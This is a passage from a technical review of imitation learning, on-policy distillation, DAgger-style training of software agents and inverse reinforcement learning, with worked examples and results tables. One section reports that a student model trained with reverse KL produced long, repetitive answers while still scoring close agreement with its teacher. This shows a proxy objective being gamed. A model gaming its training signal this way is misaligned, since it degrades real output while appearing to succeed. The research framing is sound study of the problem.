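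In the text experiment, which was far from ordinary language, a small GPT-2 model received a sequence of round, square and curly brackets and had to complete it by closing every bracket in the right order. A second model learned from the first one's completions. The gap between the two models grew as the required completions got longer.

Foster and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theory, because longer sequences require a more complex policy and the bound grows with complexity. Their rough measure of complexity, the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, did increase with length. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes performance on this task as "largely independent" of the horizon. The evidence that error need not grow with length therefore comes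 more from the proof and two control tasks than from text.

### Small errors in continuous movements

The proof for deterministic experts counts episodes in which the learner never departs from the expert. A robot whose actions vary continuously has almost no such episodes. If the expert turns a joint by 3.1416 degrees and the learner turns it by 3.1415, their actions already differ. More demonstrations make the difference smaller, but the chance of an exact match stays at zero.

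The outcome then depends on whether small differences grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these differences can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem safe. The systems they studied are stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control, meaning that the effect of a push fades exponentially.

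The result covers every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations and produces a "simple" policy. Such a policy responds smoothly to the current state and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every state. Let $\epsilon$ be the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states. For any such method, there is a task on which the extra cost is at least a constant times

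$$\min(1.05^T\epsilon,\; c),$$

where $T$ is the horizon and $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one version, the state has two coordinates, and the relevant demonstrations vary only the second. The expert responds to the second coordinate in the same way in both systems, so the learner can copy that. Suppose its response to the first coordinate is to add $a$ times that coordinate. At every step, the first coordinate is then multiplied by

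$$1.5 + a \;\text{ in system 1}, \qquad -0.875 + a \;\text{ in system 2}.$$

The expert removes the error in one step by using $a = -1.5$ in system 1 and $a = 0.875$ in system 2. The learner cannot tell which system it is in. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, multiplies the size of the error by about 1.19 at every step in either system, and any other choice is worse in one of them. With this compromise, an initial error of 0.001 grows to more than 5 in 50 steps.

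Both systems are stable if the learner does nothing, but then it fails to copy the expert in the states that the demonstrations cover. Copying the expert's response to the second coordinate removes an interaction that had kept system 1 stable.

### How robot policies can escape

Two popular techniques in robot learning produce policies that are not simple in this sense. In action chunking, the policy looks at the state once, chooses several movements, and carries them all out before looking again. It can't react to its own errors during a chunk, so it can't amplify them, and they fade because the system is stable.

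A diffusion policy, which builds each movement out of random noise, can make its randomness depend on the state. In the example, a policy could pick $a = -1.5$ or $a = 0.875$ at random at every step. Each pick has an even chance of removing the error for good. After ten steps, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that any error remains, although any remaining error would be several thousand times its original size. Engineers usually choose diffusion policies because people demonstrate a task in several ways. This analysis suggests that these policies can help even when the expert has only one way of doing it.

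Simchowitz and colleagues tried both techniques on a simulated version of their difficult system. With ordinary behavior cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, while the error when the policy controlled the system rose. A diffusion policy did better, and executing movements in chunks of four or eight improved it further. But random movements beat every learned policy, which shows how artificial the test was. The researchers call this evidence very preliminary.

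More varied demonstrations can also solve the problem. If the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, the demonstrations also show how the expert corrects the first coordinate. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary behavior cloning then avoids exponential growth in errors, if the policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable. Pomerleau's shifted road images and the noise that Duan and colleagues added to their block-stacking program provided this kind of variety. But if a system is unstable when left alone and has enough dimensions, there are tasks on which no policy learned only from recorded demonstrations avoids exponential growth.

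### Which part of the warning applies to text

Text avoids the main cause of the exponential growth. When a model picks the same token as its teacher, it leaves no small error for later steps to magnify. The proof also relies on two systems that the learner can't tell apart, whereas the dynamics of text are known. Dividing a robot's movements into tokens doesn't protect it in the same way, because rounding each movement leaves a small error that can grow.

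The problem of unfamiliar states applies to text too, because demonstrations of good answers rarely show how to continue after a bad sentence. Foster and colleagues' bound for deterministic experts allows for this by assuming that any departure from the expert loses the entire reward, so the bound is low only when departures are rare. If the demonstrations are too few or the task is too hard, departures become common and the bound no longer rules out a large loss of reward.

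The same reasoning applies to a language model that operates a website or another tool, since the theorem doesn't require known dynamics. But longer tasks of this kind are often harder, like the longer bracket sequences, so their error rates may still rise with length.

### A student too small for its teacher

Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly. A small language model trained on the answers of a much larger one may not be able to. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it cannot match its target.

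Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that length can matter again in this case. They measured how far a model is from the teacher by squared Hellinger distance. With the usual loss, the trained model's distance can exceed that of the best model available to the student by a factor proportional to the length of the text, even with unlimited data.

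*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a simple case. Suppose a teacher writes strings of 10,000 digits, each zero or one. For one prompt in 10,000 it writes only ones, and for every other prompt it flips a fair coin for each digit. The student has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. It writes a one with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ on the rare prompt and $\sigma(\theta/100)$ on the others, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO.

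With $\theta = 0$, the student is perfect on all but the rare prompt. Training chooses $\theta = 1$ instead:

| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one, rare prompt | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a one, other prompts | 0.5 | 0.5025 |
| Change in average loss from the rare prompt | – | −0.38 |
| Change in average loss from other prompts | – | +0.125 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the teacher | At most 0.0002 | About 0.06 |

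The rare prompt comes up only once in 10,000 times, but its loss adds up over 10,000 digits, so it strongly influences training. The sacrifice is useless because the student still has almost no chance of writing 10,000 ones in a row, and it leaves the student about 300 times as far from the teacher as it could have been. Unfamiliar states do not cause this, since training would give the same result even if the student never had to continue from its own output.

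The data contains enough information to avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares candidate models on whole sequences, using a score that no single sequence can dominate. The selected model's distance from the teacher is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the search is impractical for large models. They also prove that no method that builds the student one position at a time can avoid a factor proportional to length in the worst case. However, in the tasks they constructed for this proof, the best possible distance is so tiny that it remains tiny even when multiplied by that factor.

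Jiang and colleagues found a practical algorithm that reduces the factor to the square root of the length, so for 10,000 tokens it would be on the order of 100 instead of 10,000. They proved this for simple models with two possible tokens. They also showed, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm restricted to the same models can guarantee a smaller factor for models of every size.

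Rohatgi and colleagues' worst case also applies to some methods that question the teacher during training, including the forward training algorithm that preceded DAgger.

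## 2023 to 2026: teachers that correct the model's own output

Scheduled sampling trained networks on their own words in 2015, but it had no expert to suggest what should follow them. A strong language model can fill that role because it gives a probability to every next token after any text. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores each token.

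SFT on teacher-written answers is simpler than on-policy distillation. Foster and colleagues had also proved that, under certain conditions, no method of querying the expert can, in general, handle long answers better than SFT does. Nevertheless, on-policy distillation has beaten SFT in many experiments, and researchers have offered several explanations.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

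Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's output. The on-policy version repeats four steps:

1. The student $\pi_S$ generates an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher $\pi_T$ processes the prompt and the answer, and computes the probability it would have given each token. It doesn't have to write anything, so this takes a single pass.
3. Each token $a$, with the text before it as the state $s$, receives the reward $\log \pi_T(a \mid s) - \log \pi_S(a \mid s)$.
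4. A policy gradient update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

Suppose the student chooses a token that it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives a probability of 0.05. The reward is $\log(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.3$. If only one other token was possible, the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.95, so choosing it would have earned a reward of $\log(0.95/0.5) \approx 0.64$.

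Weighting these rewards by the student's probabilities gives an average penalty of $0.5 \times 2.30 - 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.83$. This is the KL divergence with the student first, called reverse KL. Forward KL puts the teacher first and weights by its probabilities, which gives $0.95 \times 0.64 - 0.05 \times 2.30 = 0.49$. If the student is too small to match the teacher, forward KL pushes it to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL pushes it to avoid anything the teacher would not write.

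Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues gave the method its name in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Their version lets an engineer choose both the divergence and the share of answers that the student writes, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). Training on the student's own text is an older idea. *CoRD* (2026) lists a 2020 paper by Lin and colleagues among the methods that do this.

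*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a method that uses reverse KL and scores each token separately, ignoring its effect on later tokens. The article names DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm, as an inspiration and cites Ross and colleagues for the idea of having a teacher evaluate the states a student visits. The code is closer to that of RLHF, which already compares the policy with a reference model at every token. Thinking Machines needed to change only one line to replace the reference model with the teacher.

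One of the article's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. A reward based only on the final answer would have shown that the student was wrong, but not where its reasoning failed.

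### Scores and costs

Thinking Machines built on results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
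| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own test, Thinking Machines started with a student that had trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach the same score. The lower figure applies if the teacher's answers already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them.

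The compute saving depends on an extrapolation, because nobody ran the SFT to 2 million prompts. It also leaves out the first 400,000 answers, which both approaches needed. The calculation assumed a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the test used an 8-billion-parameter one, which worked slightly better. The student was therefore learning from a better-trained model of its own size.

### Which version matches DAgger

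DAgger trains the learner to predict the expert's action, whereas with reverse KL the teacher only grades the action the student chose. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, made the difference exact by comparing the gradients of the two divergences at a fixed state:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \| \pi_S) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_T}\big[\nabla \log \pi_S(a \mid s)\big],$$

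$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \| \pi_T) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}\big[(\log \pi_T(a \mid s) - \log \pi_S(a \mid s))\,\nabla \log \pi_S(a \mid s)\big].$$

In the first line, the tokens come from the teacher and the student learns to predict them, as in SFT. In the second, the tokens come from the student, and the expression in parentheses acts as a reward. An engineer can combine either divergence with text from either model:

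| Who wrote the text so far | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | SFT | A form of RL on recorded data |
| Student | DAgger's states and labels | On-policy distillation as Thinking Machines uses it |

The variant that uses forward KL on the student's text matches DAgger, except that DAgger also keeps the data from every earlier round. The reverse KL variant queries the teacher on the same states, but it is RL with a reward for every token.

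Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations on mathematics, with a 0.6-billion-parameter student. For the same number of training steps, training on the student's text instead of the teacher's raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, or 3.6 points when training covered up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Reverse KL beat forward KL by about 2.5 points, but it made the student's answers less varied, which gave later RL less variety to learn from. In one comparison, the reverse KL student started RL at about 45% and fell to 36%, while the forward KL student started at about 40% and rose to 45%.

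The advantage of training on the student's own text also depends on how one accounts for computing. Teacher-written answers and their probabilities can be stored and reused, while the student has to keep writing new answers. In a test with short answers, training on stored text reached 38 to 40% accuracy with much less computing. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on teacher-written text could match on-policy distillation when combining the skills of several teachers in one student.

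Training only on the student's text also has a drawback, because a student that never finds a good approach gets no practice at continuing it. *CoRD* measured the distance between students and their teachers in states that the teachers had reached. Before training, this distance was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large as in states that the students had reached, and on-policy distillation left most of it in place.

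### DAgger for software agents

These problems are worse for a model that acts over many turns. A weak student may spend an entire attempt searching the wrong files, so the teacher ends up scoring work that had no chance of succeeding. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher take some of the turns in place of the student.

Their students had to fix reported faults in real software. In each turn, the agent can reason and then use a tool, for instance to search for a file, edit code or submit the finished change. The state is the task plus all earlier turns and the tools' responses. At each turn:

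1. The teacher writes the action it would take, and the software stores it as the label for that state.
2. With probability $\beta$, the software carries out the teacher's action. Otherwise, the student writes an action and the software carries out that one.
3. The tool's response becomes part of the next state.

Supervised learning then trains the student to predict the teacher's action in every state. Suppose the student opens the wrong file at turn 5. The label for turn 5 is still the teacher's choice of file, and the label for turn 6 is what the teacher would do after this mistake.

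The method differs from the original DAgger in three ways. Each of the five rounds uses a new batch of 512 tasks instead of adding to the old data, and the software discards attempts that don't end in a valid submission. The teacher's share of the turns also stays high, dropping from 100% to 80% and then to 60%, where it remains. At 60%, the chance that the student takes every turn in a given stretch of ten is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. The training data therefore contains the student's individual mistakes, but almost none of the situations it reaches after many turns without the teacher.

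Li and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter teacher and students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on 2,338 tasks and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with automatic tests. This benchmark no longer says much about how capable a model is, but it still allows a comparison of methods within one study:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
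| RL (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger, a gap of 17 or 18 of the 466 problems that ran. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 2.8 points, so either gap alone could be due to chance. The methods ranked in the same order for both students, which is more convincing. The comparison with RL is weaker because the RL runs used only 293 tasks.

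Mixing helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student trained with mixing solved 20% of a 100-problem subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. With more data, it reached 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. In states the student reached alone, its divergence from the teacher's choices fell from 0.27 to 0.10 with SFT, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. This would be expected if SFT did not cover some of the states the student reaches on its own.

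The row in which the student starts and the teacher finishes resembles an earlier method, on-policy expert corrections, which Niklas Lauffer and colleagues published in December 2025. In that method, the expert takes over partway through the student's attempt and completes it. If the switch comes after turn 12, the expert has to continue from twelve student turns in a row, which almost never happens with turn-by-turn mixing. Mixing instead provides frequent corrections close to each mistake. In Li and colleagues' tests, mixing scored 2.8 and 2.5 points higher than their own variant of the earlier method, but they did not compare it with Lauffer and colleagues' system.

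Li and colleagues explicitly base their method on the DAgger algorithm, naming it in their title and reproducing its equations. They modeled the other variant on the 2014 follow-up that used the expert's cost-to-go, but they kept only its way of collecting data and dropped the cost estimates.

### A teacher that has the answer

A stronger teacher isn't always available, so *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student. The student receives only a question. The teacher also receives an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own words. Its advantage over the student comes from learning in context from that answer. The student writes a response, the teacher assigns probabilities to the response's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

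The method works only if seeing the answer makes the model a good teacher. On a task that involved choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 42% of the time without the expert's answer and 100% with it. The researchers read 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them, which suggests it wasn't simply copying the answer. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT-trained model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. This closeness matters because the aim was to add skills without damaging old ones.

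In one test, the model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. On questions that depended on the new facts without asking for them directly, self-distillation scored 98%, compared with 80% for SFT. In another test, a model already trained to reason at length was then trained on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its responses and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the responses' length.

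The benefit grew with model size. A 3-billion-parameter model learned too little from the examples in its input and did worse than with SFT. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 4 points over SFT, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 7. Training took about four times as long as SFT. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had no text to refer to. Ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training mostly removed these phrases.

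Shenfeld and colleagues' objective is reverse KL in theory, but forward KL worked better in practice. Their forward KL version has the same form of loss as DAgger.

Roboticists also use teachers that have more information than the student, usually in simulation, where software can report the exact position of every object. The planner that taught DAgger's Mario player, for example, could read the game's internal state. A common weakness of such teachers is that they can act on information the student lacks. A driving teacher that receives the position of a car hidden behind a truck may brake for no reason visible to the student. Similarly, a language model that already has the answer has little need to write "let me check that". *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) cites a finding that such teachers can suppress self-correction in reasoning models.

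Citations document part of the link to imitation learning. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a 2022 imitation-learning paper by Swamy and colleagues for the claim that a student must train on its own states when its teacher has extra information. They create the teacher by adding to a model's input, and they relate this idea to its closest precedent, context distillation, which came from earlier work on language models.

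Shenfeld and colleagues also say that two other papers proposed self-distillation "concurrently and independently". One of those papers shares two authors with theirs, Idan Shenfeld and Jonas Hübotter, so that paper isn't a clear case of independent reinvention.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

If SFT already copies an expert as well as any method can, it is unclear why on-policy training so often does better. A student too small to match its teacher could explain the gains in some cases, but not in Thinking Machines' test, where both models have the same design. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation, that the teacher itself is often wrong. Adam Block, a co-author, also worked on the earlier theory with Foster.

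They assume a perfect expert $\pi^*$ that the learner can't consult. The teacher it can consult is a noisy version,

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu,$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that a token comes from the noise $\nu$ instead of the expert. The learner's goal is to match the perfect expert, so it has to become better than its teacher.

Recorded answers are a poor source for this because nearly all their examples of how to write the last token follow a text that has already gone wrong. If $\eta$ is 0.2, the chance that the teacher writes a 31-token answer without any noise is $0.8^{31}$, or about 1 in 1,000. With 100 tokens, it is about 1 in 5 billion. Sriraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method using only recorded answers needs a number of them that grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $H$ is the horizon.

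A learner that writes its own text can avoid the problem. Suppose it has learned the first 30 tokens correctly. It can write them and then ask the teacher about the next one. The teacher names the right token at least 80% of the time, just as it did for the first token, so the right answer soon stands out. The number of rounds this takes grows at most with the square of the horizon. It need not grow at all if the perfect expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many tokens. In that case it is proportional to

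$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\varepsilon$ is the error the learner can accept, $\alpha$ is an upper limit on $\eta$, and $\rho$ is the highest probability the noise gives to any one token. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, noise raises this figure by only 64%.

This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues. SFT copies the noisy teacher efficiently, but even a faithful copy of that teacher nearly always fails on a long task.

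The experiments support a new form of on-policy training in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling at random. In the first experiment, a small model added 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. With a clean teacher, SFT learned fastest. With 20% noise, SFT and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher, while the new method reached perfect accuracy. Random sampling was a problem because the teacher in this test produced only random tokens after any error, so a student that sampled a wrong token got no useful guidance for the rest of the answer.

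The second experiment used school mathematics problems and a 1-billion-parameter teacher that was right about 60% of the time. All the on-policy methods beat SFT. The researchers then made the teacher's choices so random that its accuracy fell to zero, and only the reverse KL version of their variant still learned anything. The theory gives a good reason why on-policy training can beat SFT, but these tests don't show that it explains the gains elsewhere, where teachers are much less noisy. Most of the proofs also assume that the learner knows how the noise behaves.

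### Finishing from the student's worst states

The usual explanation for failures in long tasks is that errors accumulate until the student reaches states so unfamiliar that even the teacher can't give useful guidance. In October 2026, Zhao and Yu of Nvidia tested this in simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. They identified the states in which an untrained student differed most from the teacher, kept those from the fifth turn onwards, and had the teacher take over eight times from each one.

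| Success rate | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student continues from its own state | 39.9% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| Teacher takes over from that state | 44.2% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
| Teacher does test tasks from the start | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |

The teacher did better than the student in all three settings, and at least one of its eight attempts succeeded from 45%, 14% and 52% of the states from which the student had failed. Zhao and Yu conclude that error accumulation is an incomplete explanation. However, the margins are modest, and the teacher failed nine times out of ten from the shopping states. It also did much better when it started household and shopping tasks itself. The last row covers different tasks, and hard tasks may be more likely to produce late disagreements, so the drop doesn't measure the harm done by the student's mistakes, though those mistakes may still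 matter.

Zhao and Yu blame the way the teacher scores tokens. Another look around the room is reasonable at almost any moment, so the teacher scores it well, even though the student has only 30 turns. Students trained on these scores ran out of turns in about a third of household and science tasks and more than half of shopping tasks. When they added one of the teacher's successful attempts to the teacher's input, the teacher gave lower probabilities to the student's words. The drop was two to three times as large for words of hesitation and searching as for the rest of the student's reasoning.

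They then trained the teacher to give these better-informed scores without the successful attempt in its input, and used it for ordinary on-policy distillation. A 4-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on household tasks, from 34.6% to 55.9% on shopping and from 34.6% to 47.8% on science. The final rates are higher than the original teacher's. However, simply fine-tuning the teacher on its successful attempts produced more than half of the average gain. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the teacher getting better at the tasks, rather than from scores that took the ending into account.

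Ross and Bagnell's 2014 algorithm addressed a similar weakness of DAgger by using the expert's cost-to-go. In both cases, the expert's later success or failure provides information that agreement on a single step leaves out.

Zhao and Yu also tested a method that, like Li and colleagues' method, lets the teacher take some of the turns. Theirs, however, trains on the student's own turns with reverse KL. It beat ordinary on-policy distillation in only six of twelve combinations of models and settings, so the gains from mixing teacher and student turns seen on software tasks may not carry over to every kind of agent.

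### Students that can't follow the correction

A good teacher may still have little effect if the student almost never chooses the token the teacher prefers. The table shows a case with three possible tokens. The last two rows show in which direction and how strongly each divergence pushes the student's raw score for a token.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
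| Teacher's probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Push from reverse KL | −0.21 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Push from forward KL | −0.85 | −0.05 | +0.90 |

Reverse KL correctly lowers the probability of token A, but it mostly raises that of token B, to which the teacher also assigns a low probability. The probability of token C barely changes, because the size of each token's update depends on the student's current probability for that token. Forward KL directly raises the probability of C.

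Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, found this problem in real training. In their clearest example, the teacher gave almost no probability to the token the student usually used to end an answer, so training suppressed that token without teaching the student to stop in the way the teacher did. In one batch, the penalty for this token was 22.5, and among 200 sampled positions, it accounted for almost a third of the influence that tokens had on one another's updates. The answers became long and repetitive, yet the student and teacher still agreed closely on each next token, because once a text starts repeating itself, both models give more repetition a high probability.

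Zhang and colleagues showed that a teacher can give high probability to useless text when the text before it is bad. A low reverse KL therefore doesn't guarantee useful output, though Thinking Machines had called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher considers the behavior likely. Starting with SFT helped, since it taught the student to give the teacher's preferred tokens some probability. Zhang and colleagues also switched to forward KL wherever the student gave those tokens too little probability. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming.

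Another remedy is to prepare the teacher for the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a teacher becomes less accurate at finishing mathematical solutions as the student's part gets longer. DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who stays reliable in the learner's states, and this evidence suggests that a language model may not be one. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses RL to train the teacher to finish partial student solutions of random lengths, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Students then learned more from this teacher than from either the original or one trained only on complete problems.

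### Teachers with hidden probabilities

Reverse KL can't be calculated without the teacher's probability for each token the student chose, and companies often sell access to a model's text but not to its token probabilities. The teacher and student also normally have to divide text into the same tokens.

DAgger's form of supervision avoids both difficulties because the teacher only has to generate the next action. Li and colleagues' method can therefore be used with such models, although their own teacher was an open model. However, the teacher has to generate a new action at every state, which takes more computation than scoring existing text.

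Song and Zheng describe two other approaches. One trains a separate network to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student for answers that pass as the teacher's. The other compares the two models' answers to each prompt, writes a list of criteria from the differences, and rewards the student for meeting them. Both let the student learn from its own answers, but they score each answer as a whole, so they lack the token-by-token corrections that let on-policy distillation use less compute than RL.

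## 2000 to 2026: inferring a reward from demonstrations

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score a student's work, but for many tasks people have only good finished examples, such as successful grant proposals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain such examples, and an RL algorithm can then train a policy on that reward.

Roboticists have studied IRL since 2000, longer than most of the methods described so far. Apart from some experiments on small models, researchers did not try it widely on language models until around 2023. IRL is a natural fit for text generation, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe as a Markov decision process in which everything is known except the reward. RLHF infers that reward from people's comparisons and IRL from demonstrations.

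### Many rewards fit the same behavior

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Usually many do, a problem they called degeneracy.

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hallway and makes one move. It can enter the kitchen, enter the office or stay where it is, and staying earns 0. An observer sees it enter the office every time. All four of these reward functions fit:

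| Reward for the kitchen | Reward for the office | Best move | Best move if the office is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Office | Kitchen or stay |
| 5 | 6 | Office | Kitchen |
| −3 | 1 | Office | Stay |
| 0 | 0 | Any | Kitchen or stay |

The last row fits because entering the office is as good as any other move when nothing earns a reward. Once someone locks the office, the best move depends on which row's reward is used.

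The general condition, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present it, is that for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and under action $a$. The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward from each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that no single change of action would increase the expert's total reward. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, so the zero reward is consistent with every policy.

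One can also give every state a number, then add reward when the robot moves to a state with a higher number and subtract the same amount when it moves back. With a suitable adjustment for discounting, this never changes the best policy. The token credits in a DPO model have this form, so they are only one of many sets of credits that explain the same text.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a rule of thumb, since an expert may care only slightly about the difference between two options. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about the best behavior, so more data from the same situation doesn't help. For agents that also value varied actions, they resolve the ambiguity by observing the same agent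 in sufficiently different environments, such as with the office locked, or with different discounts on future rewards.

### Copying results without knowing the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoided the problem by aiming only to perform as well as the expert. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi(s)$. A policy's expected total reward is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. Abbeel later worked on RL² and MAML.

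Suppose a driver spends 70% of the time in the right lane and never crashes, while a learner spends 69% there and is in a collision 1% of the time. If the absolute values of the reward's weights on these two features add up to at most 1, the two average rewards differ by at most 0.01. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the driver under the driver's own reward, even if that reward is unknown.

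The algorithm finds such a learner as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and measure its features.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Use RL to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the margin is small.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds. An engineer can then either use a random mixture of the collected policies that nearly matches the expert, or inspect the policies and pick a good one.

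Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator with features for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. The "nasty" driver, who tried to hit other cars, was in a collision 11.7% of the time, and the learned policy 13.3%. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all traffic, and the learned policy did the same. The inferred reward still gave collisions a tiny positive weight, though the driver was indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng had warned that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

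Other researchers took IRL to real machines. Zhang and colleagues list autonomous helicopter aerobatics, object manipulation and navigation over difficult terrain among its successes.

### Taxi routes and maximum entropy

Several different policies can match the expert's features, and people also make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by modeling the probability of each whole path. Among all the distributions that match the expert's average features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which means that it favors no path more than the data requires. For a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$, it is

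$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ contains the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential form. If three routes have total rewards of −10, −11 and −12, drivers choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The zero reward no longer fits every set of demonstrations, because it predicts that drivers use all three routes equally often. Some ambiguity remains, since adding 5 to every route's reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

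The method finds the weights that make the recorded paths most likely. The gradient is the expert's average features minus the model's, so if the model's paths include more left turns than the expert's, the weight on left turns goes down. Training stops when the two averages match, which is also Abbeel and Ng's condition.

Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described the roads with 22 features, such as miles of highway and number of hard left turns, and tested the model on 7,403 trips held out from training. The route the model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best earlier form of IRL gave 77.7%. Learning from drivers improved the predictions, but the earlier method achieved most of that gain without the maximum-entropy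 formula.

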